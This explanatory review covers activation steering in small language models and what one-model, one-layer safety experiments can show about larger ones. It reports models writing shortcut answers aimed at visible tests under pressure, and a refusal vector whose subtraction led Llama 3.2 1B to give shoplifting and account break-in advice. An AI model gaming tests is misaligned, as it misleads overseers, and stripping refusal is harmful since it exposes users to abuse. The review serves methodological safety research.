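# What safety experiments on one small model at one layer can establish about larger models

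## Background: how a steering experiment works

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs. An experimenter adds a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's internal state and leaves the weights (the numbers that training produced) unchanged. Safety researchers use steering to strengthen or weaken behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), and to find out whether a model represents such a behaviour internally. Much of this work uses small models with published weights, and a typical experiment alters one model at one layer. How much that experiment can establish about larger models depends on exactly what the experimenter did.

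### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer computes these probabilities through a stack of layers.

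Steering relies on the description of a transformer's layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer takes that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part works on each token's vector separately. After any layer, a token's vector equals its original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

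Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so its contribution stays there until a later layer cancels it. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 13 therefore reaches layer 14 and every later layer as if layer 13 had produced it.

The stream's width, meaning how many numbers it contains, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 2 7B Chat has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, while Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has a width of 3,584 and 28 layers (Raj 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). The individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would produce a model that behaves exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect the 200th number in one model to correspond to the 200th in another.

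### Contrastive activation addition

An early version of the method used a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and recorded its activations (the internal vectors at a chosen layer) for each. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, then added the difference to the model's activations while it continued a new text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the model wrote a declaration of love.

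A steering vector computed from one pair of prompts is noisy, because the two prompts differ in more ways than the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs instead. Their procedure, CAA, has four steps.

1. The experimenter collects questions with two answer options, one of which shows the behaviour. A question about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) proposes to make the model use more slang and asks whether it consents. Each question gives two prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end.
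2. The model processes both prompts, and the experimenter records the residual stream at one layer, at the answer letter. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives the reason for using the last token: attention has by then carried information from all the preceding text into it.
3. The experimenter subtracts the recording without the behaviour, $h_i^-$, from the recording with it, $h_i^+$, and averages over all $N$ pairs:

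$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

4. While the model writes an answer to a new prompt, the experimenter adds the steering vector $v$ to the residual stream $x$ at the chosen layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away, and the magnitude of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

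The subtraction removes what the two prompts share, such as the topic and the wording of the question. Averaging shrinks differences that vary by chance from pair to pair, but not a difference that recurs in every pair. If "A" always marked the behaviour, $v$ would partly point from "B" to "A", so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) shuffled the letters in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

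A made-up model with only two numbers in its residual stream shows the arithmetic. Take three pairs:

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

The average difference is $v$ = (2, 0), because the first number rises in every pair while the changes in the second cancel out. A new prompt produces the state $x$ = (1, 4). Suppose the remaining layers subtract half of the second number from the first and show the behaviour if the result is above zero. Without steering, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, so the behaviour does not appear. With $\alpha$ = 1, the state becomes (3, 4) and the result is 1, so the behaviour appears. With $\alpha$ = −1, the state becomes (−1, 4) and the result falls to −3. An experimenter who had only the second pair would have got $v$ = (1, 1), a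 steered state of (2, 5) and a result of −0.5, and might have concluded that steering fails.

The later layers of a real model follow no such simple rule, so doubling the coefficient need not double the effect. Large coefficients also make the text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues limited theirs. In Llama 2 13B Chat, steered at layer 13, their corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at $\alpha$ = 1 and lowered it to 0.45 at $\alpha$ = −1. The sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect there. The probability of the sycophantic answer dropped slightly from 0.63 in both directions, to 0.60 and 0.56. But a sycophancy vector clearly changed free text from the smaller Llama 2 7B. When asked about eating only dessert, the model warmly approved with the vector added at a coefficient of 2 and advised against it with the vector subtracted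 at the same strength.

### What the experimenter has to choose

Every steering result depends on the choice of model, layer, coefficient, prompts, method of scoring the behaviour, and token positions that receive the vector. Three studies that all used CAA differed in these choices.

| Choice | Panickssery and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Raj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | Four chat or instruct models of 7B to 8B |
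| Layer | 13 in the 7B model; usually 14 or 15 worked best in the 13B | 13 in Llama, 21 in Qwen | Separate choice for each behaviour |
| Coefficients | −1 and 1 on multiple choice | −1.5 to 1.5 | −2 to 2 |
| Token positions | All after the prompt | The last token | From the start of the answer |
| Score | Probability of the matching answer; GPT-4 ratings of free text | Difference between the two answers' logits | Probability of the matching answer |

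All three studies tried every layer and chose the one with the strongest effect. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers on the same 50 test questions per behaviour that they used to report the effect. The other two studies chose the layer using separate questions, which makes their final figures a fairer measure of the effect.

Layer numbers and coefficients mean little outside the model they came from. Layer 13 is at a different fractional depth (its position as a share of all the layers) in a 28-layer model than in a 32-layer one. The residual stream also generally grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so the same added vector tends to have a smaller relative dose (its length divided by the stream's typical length) at later layers.

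A steering experiment uses prompts both to build the vector and to test it. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the groups of examples, the position of the recording and the rule for rescaling the vector together determine its direction. Two laboratories can therefore publish different "refusal vectors" for the same model. In testing, Raj found that effects measured on multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to free text.

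The choice of score can change how strong a steering effect appears. In the two-number example, if the result of the rule is treated as a difference in logits, each step of −1 in $\alpha$ lowers it by 2. As a probability, it falls from 0.27 to 0.05 on the first step and from 0.05 to below 0.01 on the second. A model whose probability is already near 0 or 1 will therefore seem hard to steer on the probability scale, even if the vector shifts its logit difference as much as any other model's. Tan and colleagues use the logit difference and define steerability as the slope of that difference against the coefficient. They also looked at individual inputs and found that, for several of their 40 datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction, which an average hides.

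An experimenter also has to check what else the vector changed. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, Panickssery and colleagues measured an average probability of 0.63 for the correct answer without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending on the vector and its sign.

### Sizes, families and kinds of model

A model's size is its parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts; "7B" means seven billion. Larger models usually have more layers, a wider residual stream, or both. Models from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe form a model family, and developers usually release a family in several sizes. Meta's Llama 2 ranges from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's older GPT-2 from 124 million to 1.5 billion.

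Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which makes it an instruction-tuned or chat model. They often do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers as the training signal. Refusal and similar behaviours depend heavily on this further training, and all the models in the table above are instruction-tuned or chat models.

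A distilled model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. The student's answers can come to resemble the teacher's, but it still has the number of layers and residual stream width of a small model.

### Why researchers use small open models

The most obvious reason to use a small model is that it needs less computing. Panickssery and colleagues made a single steering vector in less than five minutes on one GPU. Testing a vector takes longer. Trying two coefficients at each of 32 layers, for seven behaviours with 50 questions each, requires 22,400 runs of the model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined 36 models of 14 to 410 million parameters, each at 16 stages of training, on a laptop. Small models also help researchers who want to retrain a model. *Instella* (2025) notes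 that series such as Llama and Qwen include models compact enough for modest hardware. An open model brings these savings only if it is also small, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that open models often need GPUs that many academic groups can't get.

A steering experiment has to read and alter the residual stream. This is possible with an open-weight model, one whose complete weights anyone can download and run, but not with a commercial chat service that returns only text. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed model can never suffice for research on internal mechanisms. An open-weight model is sometimes enough, but some questions also require the training data or the training code.

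Downloaded weights also stay the same, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment on the identical model. A closed service may change or withdraw its models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The service no longer offers either of those GPT-3.5 versions. Even with fixed weights, differences in hardware and software can alter the output, so a careful report states which hardware and software were used.

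Given these advantages, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recommends that researchers start with smaller models, prefer the most open ones and validate the model on their specific task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that in work on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable parts, researchers use models of roughly one or two billion parameters mainly to check their methods before scaling up.

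### One trained model and claims about many

None of these reasons concerns whether a small model resembles a large one, though researchers sometimes assume that it does. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) studies whether models can learn artificial languages unlike any human one. It compares the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a laboratory mouse and argues that results from GPT-2 transfer easily to most large language models because they share its general architecture. But the same passage says that far more powerful models would be unlikely to give such clear results, since their memory would let them master the impossible languages anyway, which is a reason to expect the finding to change with size.

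Trott describes the difficulty as one of generalizing from a sample to a population. Each experiment uses one model instance, meaning one architecture with one set of starting weights, trained on one dataset. The conclusion usually concerns language models in general, or at least a large group of them. To justify it, a researcher needs to say which population the claim covers and why this instance represents it, and nobody has yet worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, calls the extent to which findings carry over to other models "a somewhat open question".

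In a small study, *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 models coding tasks with impossible constraints, followed up in tones ranging from calm to threatening, and computed how the models' activations under each tone differed from those under the calm one. In a steering test with four prompts, the 2-billion-parameter model moved in the expected direction and the 0.8-billion-parameter model moved in the opposite one. Four prompts are too few to tell whether size or chance made the difference. But a researcher who had tested only one of the models would have had a definite result and no sign that the other model responded differently.

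## What one model at one layer can establish

Usman tested Qwen 3.5 models on four impossible coding tasks. One was to return the exact sum of any list in constant time without a loop. After its first answer, the model received a follow-up message in one of eight tones and answered again. In the calm message, the user asked for the most truthful general answer. In the pressure message, the user wrote that only the visible tests mattered that day and that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. Usman ran each task five times in each tone, for 20 conversations per tone. In the 0.8B model, shortcut wording appeared in 11 of the 20 final answers under pressure and in none under calm.

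For the steering test, Usman took the average difference between the pressure and calm activations at the last token of the answers and rescaled it to a length of one. Usman then added this vector at layer 23, with a coefficient of 4 to increase pressure and −4 to increase calm. The test had four questions with two options each, and the score was the average probability of the shortcut option.

| Model | No steering | Pressure added | Calm added |
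|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| 2B | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |

Both pushes had the intended effect in the 2B model and the opposite effect in the 0.8B model. Usman calls the steering test a pilot.

### Five claims and what they need

A reader could draw several conclusions from these numbers, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | Version for this experiment | What one model contributes |
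|---|---|---|
| An effect can occur | Adding a pressure vector can raise shortcut-taking | Proof, if the measurement is sound |
| A universal claim is false | Pressure vectors do not always raise shortcut-taking | Proof, if the measurement is sound |
| A direction causes a change in this model | The pressure direction in particular raises shortcut-taking in the 2B model | Proof, with the right control vectors |
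| Most models behave this way | Pressure vectors raise shortcut-taking in most chat models | One observation |
| Larger models will behave this way | Pressure vectors will raise shortcut-taking in much larger models | One observation from outside the group in question |

One model is enough to show that an effect can occur. If the pressure vector really raised shortcut-taking in the 2B model, then this kind of steering can do so in a language model. One model can also refute a universal claim. If the vector did not raise shortcut-taking in the 0.8B model, then pressure vectors do not always raise it. Neither inference assumes that one model resembles another, but both assume that the result is real, and four prompts are hardly enough to guarantee that.

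An experiment on one small model can therefore be more useful as a warning than as a reassurance. It can show that a safeguard's failure is possible, but not how reliable the safeguard is in any other model.

A missing effect is harder to interpret. If the vector had done nothing at layer 23, the result would have applied only to that vector, at that layer and strength, on those prompts. The model might still represent pressure in a form that another layer or another set of examples would reveal. A success at one layer also does not show that the behaviour is located there, because every later layer receives the added vector too.

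The claim about larger models is separate from the claim about most models. A researcher could test a hundred randomly chosen small models and estimate precisely how often small models show an effect, but the sample would include no large models. To extend the result to larger models, the researcher needs either a trend across sizes or a reason to think size makes no difference.

### This direction, or any push of that size

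The experimenter runs the same weights on the same prompt with and without the vector, so the vector must have caused any change in the probabilities. Showing which property of the vector caused the change is much harder. Usman labels the vector "pressure", but it may also carry differences in answer length, wording or the letter that comes next.

Usman tested only the pressure vector and its reverse, the calm vector. Reversing a small vector usually reverses its effect, so each model gave one result rather than two. A vector unrelated to pressure would also have moved the average score up or down. If random vectors raise the score about as often as they lower it, roughly half of them would have produced the pattern in the 2B model and half the pattern in the 0.8B model. A shift of seven percentage points may be more than a random vector would typically cause, but Usman would have had to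 test random vectors to show that.

The choice of layer makes the steering result even harder to interpret. Usman picked layer 23 because the activations under the different tones were furthest apart there. In the 0.8B model, the distance from calm was below 2.5 at every earlier layer and between 24 and 41 at layer 23. But layer 23 is the last of that model's 24 layers, so the added vector passes only through a final rescaling and the step that produces the logits. The shortcut was also option B in every question. The test on the 0.8B model therefore measured little more than whether the vector made B more likely relative to A as the next token.

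The conversations have a similar weakness. Usman scored them by searching the answers for set phrases, counting "general case" as a sign of honesty and "visible tests" and "shortcut" as signs of a shortcut. But the calm message itself contains "general case", and the pressure message contains "visible tests" and "shortcut", so a model that only repeated the user's words would have produced part of the difference.

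Researchers use three kinds of control to test whether a direction matters. The simplest is to add random vectors of the same length as the real one at the same layer. If the real vector changes the behaviour more than nearly all of them, its length alone doesn't explain the effect. In the second control, the experimenter shuffles the labels by tossing a coin to decide which member of each pair counts as showing the behaviour, then computes the vector as before. This keeps the prompts, format and averaging the same but removes the consistent link to the behaviour. Two vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by very different amounts, so in the third control the experimenter adjusts the vectors' lengths until they all disturb the model equally on unrelated text.

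Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, combined all three controls. Their main test used CAA to make Qwen3 14B less sycophantic at layer 28, with 128 test items. They measured disturbance on neutral prompts that had nothing to do with sycophancy:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a neutral prompt, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when steering leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as steering changes them more. For example, changing the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 71% and 29% gives a divergence of about 0.10. For every vector, real or random, they searched for the coefficient that put $\kappa$ between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only the neutral prompts in this search, so they could not tune a coefficient to improve the result.

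The case for this matching comes from an approximation that holds for small pushes. For a vector $v$ with coefficient $c$,

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^{2}\,v^{\top}Fv$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a push in each direction. Two vectors of length one can have very different values of $v^{\top}Fv$, because the rest of the model reacts strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Once $\kappa$ is equal for all vectors, they differ only in how much of the disturbance affects the behaviour.

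The real vector raised the score, a difference in logits, by an average of 4.23. Luo and colleagues compared this vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds. They had decided in advance that the real vector had to beat each kind at a significance level of 0.01 after correcting for the three comparisons.

| Comparison vectors | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Vectors that beat the real one | Corrected p-value |
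|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The real vector beat the first two kinds and narrowly missed the threshold against shuffled labels. With $B$ comparison vectors, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$ before any correction, so a researcher who tests a steering vector against 20 random ones cannot get below 0.048. An initial run with 100 vectors of each kind could not have produced a corrected p-value below 3/101, or 0.03, however strong the real vector was.

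Random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real direction's effect, so some of the apparent reduction in sycophancy came simply from disturbing the model. They are also a weak comparison, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector. Luo and colleagues found that the cosines between the random vectors and the real one had a standard deviation of only 0.014, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Outperforming such vectors shows that the direction matters, but other directions may work nearly as well.

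Among the 960 comparison vectors, those with a cosine near 0.3 with the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.7 had 91%. Reversing the real vector moved the score by −3.90, so the sign of the direction clearly mattered. But the experiment could not identify the CAA vector as the model's own direction for sycophancy.

Shuffled labels fail in another way when the pair differences mostly lie along one line, because randomly reversing some of them usually leaves an average vector on nearly the same line. In the two-number example from the background section, the differences were (2, −1), (1, 1) and (3, 0), with an average of (2, 0). Reversing only the second pair gives an average of about (1.33, −0.67), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the real vector. In Luo and colleagues' test, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that beat it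 had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Adding more pairs does not automatically solve this, so Luo and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses shuffled labels report these cosines beside the p-value.

They also required the real vector to do well on the items it helped least, and there it beat none of the three kinds of comparison vector. They had not measured how readily this part of the test detects a real effect, so they treat the result as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence against it. The full set of criteria can be met, since vectors that steered towards French met it in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although none of these passes held up when the analysis allowed for a slight violation of the assumption behind the shuffled labels.

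Even a direction that beats every control may not represent what its name suggests. Luo and colleagues wrote 64 facts into two kinds of prompt, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user, which is the figure a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as one would expect if the vector made the model disagree with everybody. They built their vectors from pairs of answers in which the one with the desired behaviour always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so the vectors may partly point from "Yes" to "No".

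A higher score also did not always mean more correct answers. On 1,024 new factual claims, with vectors built from a separate part of the same dataset, steering raised the score in Qwen3 14B by 0.37 on average, but the model did not choose the right option detectably more often. In Gemma 3 27B the score fell slightly. Three human raters also judged free-text answers to mistaken users. They found that steering raised the rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and by less than 2 in Qwen3 14B. So anyone making a causal claim about one model has to state which score changed as well as which direction was steered.

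### Effects on individual inputs

All of these tests compare averages, which can hide inputs where the effect is the opposite of the intended one. Tan and colleagues plotted steerability for each input. When steering worked well on average, the values usually formed a single wide cluster. When steering worked poorly, the values often formed two clusters, sometimes on opposite sides of zero.

The answer letter explained part of the split, even though Tan and colleagues had shuffled the letters when they built the vectors. The models were still easier to steer when the answer showing the behaviour had a particular letter, which was B in one corrigibility dataset and A in a dataset about self-awareness. In the datasets with "Yes" and "No" answers, steering towards "Yes" generally worked better.

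Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 2 when the behaviour has the letter B and lowers it by 1 when the behaviour has the letter A. If each letter is used equally often, the average change is +0.5, which looks like a modest success even though the logit difference moved the wrong way on half of the inputs. An experimenter who always gave the behaviour the letter B, as Usman did with the shortcut, would report +2.

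Tan and colleagues also built vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. The datasets kept roughly the same order of steerability, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, but the vectors worked less well on average. They transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. They were less dependable for producing behaviour that the model would not otherwise show, which is what people usually want from steering.

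*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause of the uneven results. The study used 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, building each vector from 250 examples and testing it on 500 others. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The study also compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vectors. The average effect changed little, but vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Very different directions can therefore produce similar effects, which agrees with the SteerCheck result.

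Two measurements on the construction data predicted which vectors would work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's own difference and the final vector. In the two-number example, the three cosines are 0.89, 0.71 and 1, with an average of 0.87. The other measures how well the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the steering direction:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^{2}+\sigma_{-}^{2})}}$$

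The ratio divides the distance between the two groups' averages along that direction by their typical spread. Steering had a larger average effect and pushed fewer inputs the wrong way when the groups barely overlapped.

Braun (2025) extended the work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and found that about 150 pairs were enough to fix the direction for most datasets. A vector built from that many pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Vectors for easily steered behaviours stabilised with fewer pairs. More pairs help up to a point, but if the differences point in many directions, adding pairs makes the average stable without making it effective. Braun suggests that adding a single vector is too simple a method for such behaviours.

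Directional agreement is nearly the same quantity as the one that makes shuffled vectors resemble the real vector. Shuffled-label controls should therefore be least informative for the behaviours that are easiest to steer.

A researcher with only one model can take both measurements without steering it, and can report the share of inputs that moved the wrong way alongside the average. But Braun and colleagues established their predictors in one model at one layer, and they say that other models still need testing.

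### More prompts and more models

If Usman repeated the steering test with 400 prompts instead of four, the random error in each model's average would shrink to a tenth. The larger test would make clear whether the 0.8B model really responds in reverse, but it would still cover only two models.

The difference shows in the formula for the error when a researcher uses one model to estimate the average effect across a population of models:

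$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\tau^{2} + \frac{\sigma^{2}}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts, $\sigma$ is the spread of the effect between prompts within a model, and $\tau$ is the spread of the true effect between models. If $\sigma$ were 0.20 and $\tau$ were 0.065 (invented values), the error would be 0.12 with four prompts and 0.066 with 400, and no number of prompts would bring it below 0.065. A researcher with only one model also cannot estimate $\tau$, and so cannot tell how large the remaining error is.

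Some arithmetic shows how much a run of successes supports. If a share $p$ of all models shows an effect, the probability that $n$ independently drawn models all show it is $p^{n}$. The 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Models tested, all showing the effect | Lower bound on the share of models that show it |
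|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 13 | 79% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

An effect found in the only model tested could still be absent from 19 out of 20 models. Even if a four-model study such as Raj's found an effect in all four models, that would not quite establish that the effect occurs in half of all models. Usman saw the expected direction in one of two models, which gives a usual exact 95% interval of 1% to 99% for the share of models that show it.

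Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume each model is an independent draw. Models from one family share much of their training data and most of their training procedure, so four sizes of Qwen provide less evidence than four unrelated models. The bounds also assume that every model is classified correctly as showing the effect or not.

A researcher usually wants to know the size of an effect as well. Suppose that steering raises the probability of some behaviour by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in four models. The average gain $\bar{x}$ is 0.125 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.065. With four models, the multiplier $t$ for a 95% interval is 3.18. The interval for the average gain in the population is

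$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.125 \pm 0.103$$

or 0.02 to 0.23. All of it lies above zero, so the researcher can reasonably claim that steering works on average. Somebody who plans to steer one particular new model needs a different interval, which also has to allow for the spread between models:

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}} = 0.125 \pm 0.230$$

This interval runs from −0.10 to 0.35. The next model could plausibly gain three times the average or change in the opposite direction, even though all four models in the sample gained.

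Testing more models would shrink the interval for the average towards zero width. If the gains kept the same average and spread, the interval for the next model would narrow only to about 0.00 to 0.25, because models would still differ from one another. Both calculations assume that the gains are roughly normally distributed and that the new model comes from the same population as the other four. If the four have 7 billion parameters each and the new one has several hundred billion, the second assumption fails, and the interval of −0.10 to 0.35 may be too narrow.

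### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists studying words faced this problem long before anyone steered a language model. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark made famous in 1973. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people and finds that nouns score significantly higher. Another picks different nouns and verbs, tests more people and finds that verbs score significantly higher. Each result is sound for the words tested, but both experimenters claim that their results hold for nouns and verbs in general, and they can't both be right.

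Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A fixed effect is one that a researcher treats as constant across the population. The two experimenters allowed for differences between people but treated their words as if any others would have given the same result. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated two common tests, one that treats the items as fixed and one that treats the people as fixed. In extreme cases, either test could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which is at least half of the time if the intended rate is 5%.

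Usman's 20 conversations per tone have the same problem. They come from four tasks with five runs each, so an analysis that treats them as 20 separate cases supports conclusions about other random seeds of the text generator, but hardly any about other tasks. A repeat of the calm and pressure conditions in the 0.8B model, on the same four tasks, gave 8 shortcut answers out of 20 under pressure instead of 11, which gives some idea of the noise between runs. Measuring how much results vary across tasks and models would require new tasks and new models.

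In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2020), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended the complaint from words to nearly everything an experimenter holds constant, including the task, setting and measurement method. He argues that psychologists routinely state a broad claim but statistically test a much narrower one. They can either vary whatever the claim is supposed to cover or narrow the claim. In steering, an example of a claim that fits its evidence is "the pressure vector raises the probability of option B by seven points in Qwen 3.5 2B on these four questions."

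Language models can be treated as random effects even though nobody draws them at random. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) makes this argument for pictures and words. Researchers need not have drawn their stimuli strictly at random, as long as they could have chosen others and want the conclusion to cover those too. Somebody who tests Qwen 3.5 2B and writes about "small language models" is in the same position. The choice of models can still bias the estimate, and no formula corrects for a sample that consists only of the most popular downloads.

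### When one case is enough

Scientists sometimes rightly generalise from a single case. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of pure copper does not need samples from thirteen more mines. The chemist already knows from other evidence that copper atoms behave alike, so the variation between samples, $\tau$ in the terms used above, is close to zero.

Anyone who runs the same Qwen weights on the same prompts should get nearly the same result as Usman. One experiment can also illustrate a fact that holds for other models because of their architecture. For example, in any transformer with a residual stream, a steering vector added at one layer also reaches the later ones.

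The effect of a pressure vector on shortcut-taking depends on what the model learned in training, and two models with the same architecture can learn different things. Generalizing from one model therefore needs separate evidence that other models learned the same mechanism, which an experiment on that model alone cannot provide.

Studies comparing several models give some reason to expect overlap between them. Tan and colleagues found that the behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat tended to be easy in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat as well, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets. The correlation was also high for every other pairing among four models, which included Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If that is right, a researcher can use a small model to guess which behaviours will be easier to steer in another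 model.

However, a rank correlation measures only the order of the behaviours. It would be just as high if every effect in the second model were a tenth of the size, and individual behaviours can still respond differently. The unevenness between inputs carried over less well, with a correlation of 0.47 between the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models. Researchers still have to check the size and sign of the effect for each behaviour in each new model.

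## Testing every layer and matching the strength

The same steering procedure can succeed or fail in one model depending on the layer. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) built vectors from about 700 pairs of examples and steered Llama 3 8B Instruct towards conscientiousness, one layer at a time. Steering at early layers changed almost nothing. Steering at layer 15 made the conscientious answer more probable, but steering at some other layers made it less probable than it was without steering. Someone who tested only one layer could have reported any of these results as the model's response.

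The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. If an experimenter steers two models at one layer each and gets different results, the models may really differ, or the experimenter may have picked a good layer in one and a poor layer in the other. The steering may also have been stronger in one model.

### Why the layer matters

Steering can only use distinctions that the model has already computed. Whether a request is harmful depends on the whole sentence, and attention needs several layers to combine that information. A vector built from an earlier layer mostly reflects differences in wording. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) computed a refusal vector for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct from 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Subtracting it at layer 0, the first of 16, left the sample replies unchanged. Subtracting it at layer 13 made the model give advice on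 shoplifting and on breaking into an email account.

The layers after the chosen one can amplify or cancel the added vector. In a test in *Stories in Space* (2026), experimenters added a vector for happiness at one layer. It changed the residual stream there, but the change faded within a few layers and never reached the output. When they added the vector at a range of layers, the effect reached the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, meaning that later layers compensate for a disturbance.

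Counting the remaining layers gives only a rough idea of how much computation is left. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares the size of each layer's output with the size of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers.

The right layer also depends on which tokens receive the vector. In *Line of Sight* (2025), which steered a model that takes both images and text by adding vectors at the image tokens, steering worked better at earlier layers. Setting the residual stream at all image tokens to zero after layer 12 left the model's text about as coherent as before, so the image information used for the text had apparently moved to other tokens by then. A vector added to the image tokens after that point would therefore have little effect on the text.

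The choice of layer matters less for some vectors. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained separately for each layer to improve reasoning performed about equally well across layers. Training can adapt a vector to whatever the later layers do with it, while CAA only averages differences. But the vectors did not all work in the same way. The last layer's vector changed the final state in a different direction from the others, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.21.

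### Predicting the layer from the output projection

The output projection is the matrix that turns a model's final state into logits. Billa's diagnostic applies this matrix early, to the residual stream after each layer, a technique known as the logit lens. For a set of $N$ prompts with known answers, the score for layer $\ell$ is

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{w}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell^{(i)}\big)\right)_w=t_i\right]$$

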